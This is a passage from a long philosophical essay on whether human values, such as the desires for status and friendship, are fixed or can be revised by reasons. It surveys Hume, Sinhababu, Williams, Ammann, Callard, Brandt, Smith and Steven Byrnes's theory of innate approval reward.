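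Some conscientious people never seriously consider going to the party. They sit down to grade, still feeling drawn to the party but hardly feeling the motive that keeps them grading. Sinhababu explains this with Hume's observation that a desire feels more intense when its object is vivid. A party is easy to picture, but failing in an obligation is rather abstract, and reliable people don't spend much time imagining it. Similarly, if someone offered your family $100 for you to jump out of a fourth-floor window, you would refuse calmly because you wouldn't consider the offer long enough to imagine the fall.

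The point about vividness also explains how rhetoric can move people whose basic desires stay the same. In a story Hume tells, Themistocles had a secret plan to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the other Greeks' ships. The Athenians heard only that the plan was advantageous and unjust, and they voted it down. Hume doubted that this showed a great love of justice. He thought a description of the burning ships might have changed the vote, because it would have been more vivid than the word "advantageous".

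A similar explanation can cover Ruth's wish to care less about her rank. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon describes the chair of a university department who sets aside his personal interests when he makes official decisions. Scanlon thinks one desire outweighing another can't fully explain this, because the chair judges that his interests are irrelevant. Sinhababu replies that the chair has a strong aversion to letting those interests decide, and doesn't bother to weigh them because he knows the aversion will stop him from acting on them. If Sinhababu is right, Ruth's wish to care less is one more desire, and its influence depends only on its strength. It could stop her from boasting in the staff room without weakening her desire for rank.

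### Roberta sees a film

A case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall is harder for Sinhababu. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, only vaguely aware of poverty and suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South who have lung disease, earn low wages and face violence when they try to form a union. She is shocked and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks she has acquired a new motive simply by becoming vividly aware of a reason to act.

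Sinhababu argues that Roberta's shock is evidence of a desire she already had. People feel displeasure when they learn that something they are averse to is more common than they thought, so Roberta must already have been averse to other people's suffering. He imagines another student, Pinkerton, who is somewhat sadistic and dislikes seeing working-class people get ahead. Pinkerton understands the film just as well and looks for a summer job breaking up unions. The review of *Humean Nature* finds this convincing and adds a morally neutral case, in which a carefree woman called Carrie reads about compound interest, panics and begins saving for retirement. It would be odd to say that she hadn't previously wanted to be financially secure.

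Pinkerton's case shows that the facts in the film don't determine what someone will want after seeing it. But Roberta might have differed from him only in being ready to acquire a desire when she saw people suffer, not in already having one. Sinhababu compares her desire to his own strong desire that his mother not come to harm, which he seldom thinks about. But he presumably has years of other evidence for his desire, while the main evidence for Roberta's is her reaction to the film, which is what's in dispute. Evidence from before the film would help, such as whether she used to wince when a classmate got hurt.

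Sinhababu also argues that his theory is simpler. Everyone agrees that desires explain why hungry people eat, so an account of Roberta that uses only desires doesn't need to add a second source of motivation. In *Humean replies to Regard for Reason* (2019), he defends this argument against the philosopher Joshua May, who thinks the rival theories are equally simple. Sinhababu counts processes by what they connect, so a process leading from a belief alone to a new desire would be an extra one. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between theories that explain the same facts equally well, but it is weaker evidence about the brain, which didn't evolve to be simple.

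### Williams lets deliberation do more

Bernard Williams kept Hume's starting point but gave deliberation a much larger role. On the interpretation he favours in *Internal and external reasons*, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve something in their "subjective motivational set", which includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and habits of evaluation. But not every desire gives a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol, though he believes he has.

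Williams thinks deliberation involves more than looking for means. People also work out how to fit several aims together, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or settle what would count as an entertaining evening. A person may want something because she hasn't properly imagined it, and stop wanting it once she does. Imagination can also create new desires. Williams concludes that we shouldn't think of a person's set of motivations as "statically given".

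Williams insists that deliberation has to start from something in a person's existing set of motivations. In a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family tell him he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that if Owen has a reason to join anyway, he would come to want to join if he deliberated correctly, whatever he wanted at first. But then he would have no motivation to start deliberating from. If he started from one he already had, such as a buried pride in his family, the reason would depend on his own motivations after all.

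Ruth's friend told her that she can come first only if someone else comes second. That is a reason for Ruth to care less about her rank if she dislikes seeing colleagues lose, but if she were more competitive, it might encourage her. Hume, Williams and Sinhababu could all agree with this.

Williams and Sinhababu might disagree about Ruth if she imagines, in detail, being the best teacher in the school, finds the prospect rather lonely and no longer wants it. Williams can say that she has lost a desire. Sinhababu discusses a man who wants to marry until he sees an unhappy couple. He says the sight strengthens the man's aversion to a bad marriage more than his desire for a good one, so the desire remains but the aversion now outweighs it. If the same is true of Ruth, she should still feel a pang when somebody else wins the teaching prize. Williams's theory doesn't require that pang. It allows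 anything in a person's motivational set to change, so it gives little support to the idea of a fixed core.

### What experience can't teach

Hume and Williams leave open where a person's first desires come from. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that some of these desires must be inherited. They begin from Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is" and turn it into an argument about learning.

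An animal can sense what the world is like, but not how much things are worth to it. A baby is something for its mother to look after, a meal for a predator and a place to live for a parasite. The baby is the same in each case, so the differences must come from the animals. An animal that began life with no preferences, only a general ability to find patterns in what it sensed, could learn everything observable about its offspring without learning whether to feed them or eat them. So no animal can get all its values from experience.

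Learning can extend an animal's values only if it has some to start with. If food is already rewarding, the animal can come to value whatever leads to food. Tooby and colleagues call the necessary starting point an "irreducible core set" of ways of assigning value. They think people must in some sense know from the start, among other things, that social approval is better than disapproval. They also list friendship as a separate domain with its own standards.

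Tooby and colleagues propose deciding what belongs in the core by asking whether one motive could have developed out of another. People don't need a special desire to walk, because walking gets them to other things they want. Food and friendship, however, need separate motives because they have to be chosen by different criteria. Flavour and calories matter in choosing food but don't help people choose friends, for whom traits such as kindness matter. Tooby and colleagues accuse psychologists of playing a "shell game" by calling a motive secondary without saying how people acquire it and from what.

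The central argument is persuasive, but it proves only that some motivational content is innate, not how much. Tooby and colleagues say that the real debate is about the size of the core. The wish for prestige might still develop from the inherited sensitivity to social rewards that Heyes accepts. To rule this out, Tooby and colleagues would have to show that no realistic learning process could produce the wish from that sensitivity. For status, they assert this more than they demonstrate it.

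The argument also does not show whether an innate valuation can later fade or give way to a different one. Tooby and colleagues call a trait "innate" if it develops reliably across the normal range of human environments, and a trait can meet that definition without being permanent. Milk teeth, for example, are innate in this sense, and children lose them.

A defender of the fixed core might extend the argument to adults. If a newborn can't perceive value through its senses, neither can a forty-year-old, so it may seem that Ruth can't acquire new ends any more than a baby could acquire its first ones. Any change in her ends does have to work through a brain that evolution shaped, but that brain may make new ends out of old ones. When Heyes's Victorian child came to enjoy standing up for adults, his new value grew out of an inherited liking for smiles but was no longer a means to them.

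### Whatever changed was only a means

A quick reply to the case of the Victorian child is that he stands up because he enjoys it, so he really wants enjoyment, and standing up is just one way to get it. The same reply works for almost any apparent change of values. In *Can We Change Values?*, a recorded conversation from Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard talks about someone who cares about both clothes and space in her room. The economist Robin Hanson answers that in standard decision theory, having lots of clothes would be a strategy rather than a value.

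Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one*, a LessWrong post, that human values are malleable. One reader of her series rejected this, saying that our real terminal values are the ones we don't want to change, and that what Ammann calls value change is change in instrumental values. For example, the reader said that preferences about how to organise society should change over time, but only because some deeper value determines how they should change. The reader admitted that actual people aren't coherent enough to have immutable terminal values.

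That admission leaves the fixed view without most of what it needs. If terminal values are the ones a person wants to keep, she may still lose them. Someone may dread ceasing to love an old friend and cease to love him anyway. The definition could also leave out much of the evolved core. Ruth would be glad to lose her wish for rank, so it wouldn't count as a terminal value, even if it was inherited and harder to change than anything else about her.

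A 2026 post asking why some values seem impossible to change gives a better example. Its author couldn't decide to desire their own misery or pain. Hardly anyone could, and the aversion to pain is as good a candidate for a fixed value as any. But being unable to change a value at will is different from being unable to change it through argument. People can't simply decide to believe that Paris is in Spain either, yet they correct their beliefs about geography by looking at a map. Friendship and status may also be less firmly fixed than the aversion to pain. A person who could never want to be despised might still come to care much less about being admired.

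Ammann anticipated the reinterpretation strategy and answered it with two examples. In the first, a man who likes chocolates wants a yellow box because he thinks there are chocolates in it. He loses interest when he learns that it is empty, and clearly only a means has changed. In the second, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and comes to love it. A defender of fixed values can say that Garry always wanted pleasure and has found another source of it.

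Ammann thinks this reply relies on two meanings of "fundamental". A fundamental value may be one that is slow to change, as hunger is probably harder to alter than a taste for particular foods. Ammann accepts that values can be fundamental in this sense, since slow change is still change. Or it may be one that never changes, so that any value that does change counts as instrumental. On this second meaning, the theorist can always find a higher value to keep fixed. Garry wanted the yellow box for the chocolates, the chocolates for tasty food, and tasty food for pleasure. Ammann objects that a theory that can fit any change in values this way explains nothing. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't tell anyone whether he will take up jazz next. She adds that treating every changeable value as instrumental would also impoverish the way people talk about what they value. A friend who can describe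 what she finds marvellous in a poem gives Garry more to aspire to than one who calls poetry an effective strategy for getting pleasure.

### Could anything refute it?

Ammann's objection works against a theorist who identifies the deeper value only after the fact. If the theorist names that value in advance and predicts what else should follow from it, the theory can turn out to be wrong.

He might claim that Ruth wants respect only as a way of being liked. If that were true, she would lose interest in respect once she was sure that people liked her, as the man lost interest in the yellow box, and any other way of being liked would satisfy her just as well. The studies of status and acceptance that Anderson and colleagues reviewed are a rough test of this claim and count against it.

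The claim that people do everything for pleasure is harder to test. According to Sinhababu, people feel pleasure at the prospect of getting almost anything they want, and they want many things besides pleasure. So we would expect Garry to enjoy a poem whether he reads it for pleasure or for its own sake. One could ask whether he would give up poetry for a pill that felt just as good. But if he refused, and a defender of the claim replied that refusing must give him pleasure too, then no answer Garry gave would count against the claim.

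Sinhababu's own claim about basic desires does better, because he says how to recognise a desire apart from what it makes people do. He says a desire also affects what they enjoy, what upsets them and what they notice. Suppose that after the conversation Ruth no longer enjoyed praise, was no longer hurt by snubs, and stopped noticing whom the head congratulated, but her beliefs about what respect might bring her hadn't changed. She would then seem to have lost a basic desire because of an argument.

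Sinhababu could reply that the argument caused her to lose the desire for respect without persuading her out of it, much as a lecture can send someone to sleep without giving him a reason to sleep. This can be tested by whether the loss depended on how good the argument was. If she would have kept the desire after hearing a bad argument from the same friend, and if it came back when she found a mistake in the good one, it would be very hard to deny that reasoning had removed it. If any long and sympathetic lunch would have had the same effect, Sinhababu would be right about her.

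## The view that reasons can revise the values themselves

To show that reasons can change values, one needs cases in which a person comes to want something different for its own sake because she has seen a good reason to. Showing that values change isn't enough, because a head injury can also change what someone wants. Nora Ammann's argument is mostly about whether values change at all. The philosopher Agnes Callard tries to show that the change can be rational.

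Ammann describes three kinds of value change. Anna eats meat, comes to think that animals matter morally, and becomes a vegetarian. This is value replacement, because a new value takes the place of an old one on the same subject. Bob has always valued courage and comes to value compassion as well, which is value development. Clara's change is value refinement, because she used to think that honesty meant not saying things she knew to be false, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

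Some apparent changes in values don't count as real ones. Someone who obeys a man with a gun has changed only her behaviour. A change that was bound to happen may only develop a value the person already had. Ammann therefore requires that the person could have changed in a different way. Clara's change meets this requirement, because she could instead have decided that white lies are harmless, or that it matters whether people tell the truth gladly or grudgingly.

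Ammann uses the example of a child who hates all violence to answer the possible objection that Clara's values never changed because her later view was hidden in her from the start. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that violence stays rare only where the state has a monopoly on force. If one of these was already settled, nobody could have told which by looking at the child, so assuming a hidden value doesn't help predict what she will believe. If neither was settled, and the outcome depended on what she later read and lived through, then her values changed.

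But a value can pass this test without any reason having changed it. If the child could just as reasonably have gone either way, her reasons didn't decide the outcome, which may have depended on which teacher she had. On a strict reading, the test would even exclude a change that a good argument made unavoidable for anyone thinking clearly. Ammann says only that the person could have gone another way "in the relevant sense", which presumably covers someone who might never have heard the argument. She leaves which changes are legitimate for a separate discussion.

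### New subjects and old motives

Ammann's main argument starts from the premise that nobody begins life with a complete model of the world, so people keep meeting things they have never thought about. Reliable contraception changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs may change attitudes to parenthood. If people had held their values about such things from the start, they would always have needed some representation of artificial wombs. Ammann finds that very unrealistic and concludes that people have to form new values.

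This conclusion doesn't always follow, because a value can apply to things its owner has never imagined. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need a new value to dislike the dentist's drill, and someone who wanted respect in 1990 didn't need one to want followers on social media later. The argument is stronger when a person's existing values don't settle the new case. Suppose a man thinks that a child's mother is both the woman whose egg it came from and the woman who gave birth to it. Once these can be two different women, he has to decide who counts as the mother, which his old idea of motherhood left open.

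The argument from novelty gives little reason to think that anyone could stop wanting friends or status, because neither is a new subject. Children experience company, praise and snubs very early, and if the drives for friendship and status are innate, children are ready to care about these experiences.

Refinement and development, two of Ammann's kinds of change, can still affect an old motive. If a colleague hid one of Ruth's mistakes from her, Ruth might decide that a real friend would have told her, and so refine what she wants from friends. She might also develop a love of her subject that competes with her love of praise. Replacing an old motive is harder. Anna replaced her view about eating animals, but she may still like the smell of bacon.

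### Choosing without knowing what one will want

The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about deeper changes than Clara's. She calls an experience transformative if it changes a person permanently and fundamentally, in ways that are hard to imagine beforehand. Examples are having a child, living in a completely unfamiliar culture and nearly dying. Most people have at least one such experience, and Ammann points out that people don't generally go out of their way to avoid them, whereas a utility maximiser might.

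These cases are good evidence that people's deepest values change, but weaker evidence that reasons change them. A woman who had not much wanted a baby, and now can't imagine preferring anything to him, was changed by living with him and needn't have considered any argument.

She may not even have been able to choose motherhood rationally. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that someone deciding whether to have a child, marry or emigrate is choosing between two personalities with different reasons, and that any advice would arbitrarily favour one of them. Paul suggests that the choice could be rational if the person wants to acquire new preferences, whatever they turn out to be. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, objects that this desire is as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child, so it can't explain why anyone would choose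 one over the other.

### Callard on learning to care

Callard was once a vegetarian. While visiting relatives in Hungary, she decided that refusing the meat they had cooked made her a bad guest, so she set out to eat it and enjoy it. She calls this self-cultivation. She already valued hospitality, and she changed her diet and tastes to suit it. Someone who believes that people have a fixed core of values can easily accept this kind of change.

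Aspiration, in her sense, is different. Her example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relax him or impress anyone, and it takes time and money from things he already cares about. He could say he is doing it for the value of music, but this would sound hollow because he doesn't yet appreciate that value.

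Callard thinks Bill has a proleptic reason, an unusual kind of reason she introduced in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). One side of such a reason appeals to the person as he is now, and only the person he hopes to become can fully see the other side. Bill might go to concerts partly because he likes the friend who goes with him, while suspecting that the music itself would be a better reason if he could hear what she hears.

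In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) considers a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Bill's love of music follows from values he already had, he has only worked out what those values implied. If it doesn't, it came to him by accident or from outside, and he didn't change himself. Either way, he hasn't given himself a new value.

She answers that both halves of the dilemma assume that Bill's earlier self sets the standard for his later one. She thinks that in aspiration the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. When Bill suspects that he is missing something in a quartet, whether he is right depends on how it sounds to someone who can hear it properly, as he hopes to do. Bill's present hunches and desires still cause what he does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past, but whether the hunches are good depends on a value he hasn't yet grasped.

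If Callard is right, aspiration can make a change of values rational, which Paul's examples alone don't show. But her answer depends on there being something in the music for Bill to discover. She says she is assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. Without that assumption, a man could aspire to snobbery. He could find a mentor, practise noticing people's accents and shoes, feel that he was getting better at it, and be glad afterwards that he had become more selective about his company. The status-loving agent described earlier could also foresee that it would be glad to have changed, and that gave it no reason to change. Callard needs to explain why the music lover's gladness should count for more. She can do so if music really is worth loving, but then her account depends on there being facts about what is worth wanting.

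A follower of Hume would say that Bill must already have liked music a little, and that this liking explains his progress just as hospitality explains Callard's new diet. Callard expects this reply and compares Bill's early appreciation to the spongy mud of a swamp, which gives little support, but she admits that the metaphor won't persuade anyone who denies the distinction. She then turns to university students, many of whom take art history or physics partly to find out what there is to want, whereas a good shopper knows what she wants before she enters the shop. Nor do parents and teachers decide for these students, as they do for small children. This is fairly good evidence that people set out to acquire values they can't yet describe, although Sinhababu could say that the students were curious all along.

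*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. The reviewer thinks her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue, and neither a desire nor a reason to pursue it. Callard has to claim that Bill likes music enough to get him started but not enough to explain where he ends up. This seems true of many people who have learned to love something difficult.

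It is less clear that aspiration can give anyone a new social motive. Another of Callard's examples, Sheila, has been single for a long time and is content, but starts dating because she suspects it has some value she doesn't yet see. An evolutionary psychologist might say that Sheila wanted a partner all along and hadn't noticed.

### Criticising one value with another

In their conversation on Minds Almost Meeting, Robin Hanson told Callard that people should doubt their values because they picked most of them up hastily, from parents, films and so on. He suggested that people could check their values for consistency. Callard replied that he would be relying on the value of consistency without questioning it. If he asked whether his values led to a flourishing life, he would be relying on the value of flourishing. Criticizing any value seems to require another value that goes unquestioned.

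Hanson answered that beliefs work the same way. To check whether a thermometer is accurate, you have to trust something else, such as another thermometer, but you can check that one too. Similarly, Ruth could ask on Monday whether her wish for status is good for her friendships, and on Tuesday whether her friendships are holding her back. She always relies on some value, but it needn't always be the same one. Callard objected that some philosophers, such as Descartes, have looked for a belief that needs no support from other beliefs, and nobody has a similar project for values. This is a real difference, but Hanson's claim that people can revise their values a few at a time doesn't require such a foundation.

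Callard's own book supports him. Philosophers often compare a person who revises her values to a crew that must rebuild its boat at sea. Callard points out that the boat doesn't have to keep its shape, and that the crew could turn a rowboat into a trireme, an ancient warship, without landing. So even though we criticise values with other values, that doesn't show that some of them are permanent.

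Argument has limited power to revise values. It can't move a listener who cares about nothing it mentions, as Williams held in the case of Owen Wingrave. And when two of a person's values conflict, the conflict alone gives her no reason to give up one rather than the other. Callard described revising values for consistency as making "the math of your desires work out". She thinks people who do this will protect whatever matters most to them, so the changes will be shallow.

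### Brandt's repeated exposure to the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure meant to test desires without relying on any values. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, but Sennett warns in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that it is not the treatment therapists call by that name.

Brandt's procedure tests a person's desire for something she wants for its own sake. She repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at suitable moments. Nobody may influence her with their prestige, with words such as "good" or "shameful", with rewards or punishments, or by putting her into a relaxed state. Brandt calls the desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

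This seems sensible for some desires. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him might lose his fear by dwelling on all the dogs that haven't. Brandt also thought that severe deprivation in childhood could produce mistaken desires. One example might be a craving for recognition in someone whose parents neglected him.

Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so early and so firmly that no facts will change them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett points out that this would include the desire of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. Similarly, if no amount of reflection could weaken the evolved wish for status, Brandt would have to call it rational for that reason alone. Sennett suggests a better classification, in which desires that would fade in light of the facts are irrational, those that the facts would create or strengthen are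 rational, and those that the facts would not change are neither.

One also can't easily say that the alcoholic is ignoring relevant facts. According to Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt counts a fact as relevant to a desire only if it affects the desire. If a drinker reads what alcohol does to the liver and wants a drink as much as before, the information wasn't relevant by Brandt's definition.

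Piper also thinks Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. Sennett has a similar worry. Drugs and rewards can change desires too, so even if information changes a desire, it doesn't follow that the desire is the kind of thing that should respond to information. He adds that people don't normally need vivid repetition to appreciate a fact. If you learn that a mushroom is poisonous, you don't have to picture it thirty times before you believe it.

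Brandt could reply that he allows only true information. But a vivid falsehood, repeated often enough, would probably weaken a desire just as well. If so, the change doesn't depend on how good the person's reasons are.

### Smith's coherent set of desires

The philosopher Michael Smith offers a procedure that looks more like reasoning. People can examine their desires as a whole and try to make them into "a more coherent and unified desiderative profile", or set of desires. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, compares this to looking for one scientific theory that covers many separate observations.

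Suppose a woman wants to visit her sick uncle, ring a lonely neighbour and write to an old teacher. She may notice that she wants all three because she doesn't want these people to feel forgotten. If she comes to want nobody to feel forgotten, this new desire gives her a reason to call a cousin she has ignored for years. Her old wish to go on ignoring the cousin now looks arbitrary, and she may lose it. In Smith's words, systematic reasoning "creates new underived desires and destroys old", where an underived desire is one for something for its own sake.

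Hills, who wrote the essay as a philosophy student, doubts that rationality requires any of this. Someone who likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas isn't irrational for not liking all dogs. Conflicting desires also differ from contradictory beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so one must be given up, but a man with five dollars who wants to give five dollars to each of two charities has no reason to wish he cared about only one of them.

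Smith once argued that fully rational people would end up with the same basic desires, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he says that this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who study each other's premises carefully and reach different but coherent moral views. We could say which of them reasoned badly only if we already knew which things are desirable, and their reasoning was supposed to reveal that.

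Smith's newer argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on those beliefs, and Smith thinks the best agents very reliably do what they have most reason to do. An agent is less reliable if his present desires might ruin his future plans, or if other people might thwart him. Smith concludes that ideal agents would all want everyone to have the abilities needed to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. On his view, anyone who lacks these two desires is open to criticism, whatever else he wants.

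This result would be important because it would mean that reasons apply to people whatever desires they started with, but it is doubtful that the argument works. Smith compares agents to parasites, which can also be better or worse examples of their kind, depending on how well they live off their hosts. A selfish man might agree that he would be a better example of an agent if he cared about other people, but not see why that should matter to him.

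### Wanting to outrank one's colleagues

Suppose Daniel, an architect, wants to rank above the people he trained with for its own sake. Each promotion has pleased him for about three weeks, and after each one the friends he has lunch with have become a little more guarded around him. He is now putting these facts together for the first time.

Part of what Daniel wants may change at once. If he wanted the next promotion because he thought it would make him happy for years, he will stop wanting it for that reason. This changes only what he wants as a means, and we can explain it without Brandt or Smith. He may still want to rank above the others.

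To follow Brandt's procedure, Daniel would picture the fourth week after the promotion, when his new title is just a line in his email signature and the others at the lunch table go quiet as he sits down. He would do this whenever he caught himself comparing his career with theirs. After some months, the thought of promotion might bring that silence to mind before anything else. If he then no longer wanted to outrank anyone, Brandt would say that the desire had been irrational.

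But Daniel may picture all of this perfectly and still want to win as much as ever. Someone who wants to come first doesn't necessarily mind that the pleasure is short. Brandt would then have to call the desire rational, even if Daniel wished he didn't have it. The procedure might also weaken or remove Daniel's desire for friends, if he keeps thinking about friends who cool towards him whenever he does well.

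If he follows Smith, he will ask how his wish to outrank these people fits with the rest of what he wants. He likes seeing his friends do well, he is pleased when strangers design good buildings, and he doesn't think less of anyone for being junior. Wanting eight particular people to be below him doesn't fit with any of this, and it is damaging friendships he values. He concludes that outranking them isn't worth wanting. If he is as coherent as Smith hopes, he will then stop wanting it, without months of practice.

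Daniel might reach a different conclusion if his desires or views were different. If he were also competitive about running, chess and crosswords, a general desire to come first would unify most of what he wants, and his friendships would be what didn't fit. Or he might agree with Hills that he can want both rank and friends, and just regret that he can't have as much of each as he would like. Smith's newer argument would count against sabotaging a rival's designs, but probably not against competing fairly for the job.

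Even the first Daniel may change his mind without losing his desire. Callard argues, against theories like Smith's, that someone who judges that she ought to stop valuing something hasn't yet stopped valuing it. Smith allows for self-control in such cases. He imagines an agent who pinches himself whenever he isn't inclined to do what he thinks best, and the pain then gives him the right inclination. If Daniel pinched himself every time he opened the application form, he might never apply, but he would still want to win.

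Daniel could also use Brandt's procedure to bring his feelings into line with what he has already concluded. The objection that the procedure is only conditioning would then matter less, because he would have chosen the conditioning for a reason.

Hanson told Callard that he had changed in this way himself. He began by wanting the usual markers of success but came to care about them less, partly because he met high-status people and thought they got little out of their status for the effort and luck it had taken. He had also found other things that attracted him more. Callard thought he still cared about status, but that he had come to care about having real insights and now wanted status only for those, though he was still a bit unhappy about some of the honours he lacked. Hanson replied that wanting something only under certain conditions is a way of wanting it less. Both interpretations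 could also apply to a Daniel who no longer cared about promotion at a firm whose buildings he despised, but who lay awake when a friend won a prize for a better building.

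## The view that social drives are fixed but what they attach to can move

If Callard was right that Hanson had only become choosier about what he wanted status for, his desire for status stayed the same while what he wanted it for changed a great deal. On a third view of human values, this is the usual pattern. People inherit a few social drives, such as the desire to have others think well of them, and no argument removes these. But the people around them, experience and argument, rather than the drives themselves, determine whether they take pride in exam results, generosity or a knowledge of trains. What they come to take pride in can be among their deepest values.

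This view keeps the fixed starting point that Hume's followers want, and it allows people to come to want new things for their own sake, as Callard thinks they do. Without a mechanism, though, it is only a compromise between those two rival views. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has proposed a detailed mechanism.

### How approval could be an innate reward

Byrnes compares the brain to a reinforcement learning system, a program that learns from a signal called reward. The programmer writes a rule that says which events count as good or bad, and the program gradually learns to do whatever brings more reward. He thinks evolution supplied the rule in humans. It counts pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and it covers dozens of other things. Desires are separate from the rule and develop with experience. A child who has never tasted ice cream doesn't crave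 it, but after tasting it she does. A person's desires can therefore change throughout her life while the rule stays the same.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes places this rule in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and almost everything a person knows in other regions, mainly the cortex, which learn from scratch. This makes it hard to explain how social rewards work. The brainstem can react to sugar because it receives signals from the tongue. But if Jun tells you that Xiu finds you attractive, that news exists only as a pattern in your cortex. An innate drive would have to respond to that pattern even though your genes couldn't have specified it in advance.

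Byrnes's solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices and eye contact. Other parts of the brain learn to predict the brainstem's reactions. This is why someone afraid of spiders flinches when she hears there is one behind her. In the same way, the brain learns from its own experience that thoughts about happiness go with being happy.

Now suppose you notice your friend Zoe. Byrnes thinks that for a fraction of a second your brain stops attending to your own bodily feelings, so any thought about feelings at that moment is about hers. The predictor that learned from your happiness responds to Zoe's, and the brainstem treats the signal as information about her because it has just detected a person. Her pleasure is rewarding because you regard her as a friend, and more so if the encounter feels important. It would be unpleasant if you regarded her as an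 enemy.

This explains sympathy but not the wish for approval, which Byrnes traces to the situations where the circuit would be most active. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and so does someone walking up and saying hello. At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you, so the feelings you pick up are mostly about you. You therefore learn to want people to be pleased with you in particular. Byrnes calls this part of the reward system Approval Reward.

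The predictors respond to thoughts, so the other person doesn't have to be present. Imagining a friend's admiration gives a fainter version of the same reward, and people can do it whenever they like. Byrnes thinks most people do it thousands of times a day without noticing. Whenever someone important to him praised one of his blog posts, he had an urge to reread it. He eventually concluded that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

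Byrnes explains pride as this kind of imagined approval. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can feel slightly proud of hers when she is home alone. In a December 2025 post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he applies the idea to long-term plans. He thinks a person saving up for a car is probably already enjoying the process, because she is telling her friends about her progress or imagining that she is, even though she may seem to be putting up with something unpleasant for a later benefit.

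People follow norms for similar reasons, and they mostly follow the norms of people who matter to them. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Imagined approval also helps explain why people keep rules when nobody could find out. The thought of a friend's disapproval can hurt even when she will never hear what happened, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a huge spider inside may be nervous despite knowing that it can't escape.

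In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggests that people have one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, which correspond roughly to prestige and dominance. He doesn't think they need a separate innate drive for rank. On this account, Ruth enjoys the thought of her colleagues admiring her, and at her school they admire the best teacher. The studies Anderson and colleagues reviewed pose a difficulty for this view, because status predicted well-being even after the researchers allowed for how liked people felt. Byrnes might answer that admiration is just a stronger form of approval, but he would need to explain why people respond to it differently.

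### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes is very confident that the brain has innate drives and learned predictors, fairly confident that people briefly simulate each other's feelings, and much less confident about the circuit that turns this simulation into sympathy and a wish for approval. Nobody has found the cells that would register someone as a friend or an enemy. He guesses that they are among the many small, unstudied groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. The third version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch.

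The animal evidence Byrnes cites is only suggestive. In one experiment, rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. Byrnes admits that this could happen without his circuit. A rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

Another difficulty is that some people care a lot about being admired and little about others' suffering, or the reverse, even though one circuit is supposed to produce both. Byrnes explains this by saying that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want admiration. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming and avoids it will mostly learn sympathy. This could be true, but until someone measures these reactions separately, almost any combination of sympathy and desire for admiration would fit the theory.

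Approval might also become rewarding through ordinary learning, without a special brain circuit. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, suggests that infants learn to value approval because a contented parent brings food, warmth and gentle touch, while an angry one brings loud, unpleasant noise. The baby would come to treat the parent's mood as good or bad in itself, as Heyes's Victorian child came to enjoy standing up. The paper proposes this as a possible history and doesn't test it against the idea that a special circuit makes approval rewarding.

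Byrnes prefers the innate explanation, partly because he thinks, based on studies of heredity, that adults' personalities differ mainly in the strength of their drives. He thinks some sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward because other people barely arouse them. Such people would be harder to explain if every baby with a normal ability to learn learned the drive from its parents. But under either account, an adult could enjoy approval for its own sake, and the people around her could determine what she is proud of. The accounts differ more over whether that enjoyment could later fade.

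### Wanting to be someone who wants something

Ruth wants to be admired for her rank and wishes she didn't. Sinhababu would treat that wish as one more desire. Byrnes has a theory about where such desires come from.

He starts with an agent that has no Approval Reward. If it wants to cure cancer, the main effect of that desire is to make a cure more likely, so it has a reason to want to want a cure. All its meta-preferences come from its ordinary desires in this way, so it wants to preserve its goals.

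Humans also form meta-preferences by imagining how others see them. When Ruth thinks of herself as the kind of person who wants to be top of the school, she sees herself partly as others would and imagines their approval or disapproval. The reward depends on what she is thinking, whether or not she acts on the desire.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends love the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will see walking as what he really wants and reading as an addiction that kept him indoors. With bookish friends, he will instead see reading as his real interest and his walks as restlessness. He might enjoy each activity just as much in either case. In general, Byrnes thinks the desires people endorse are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds.

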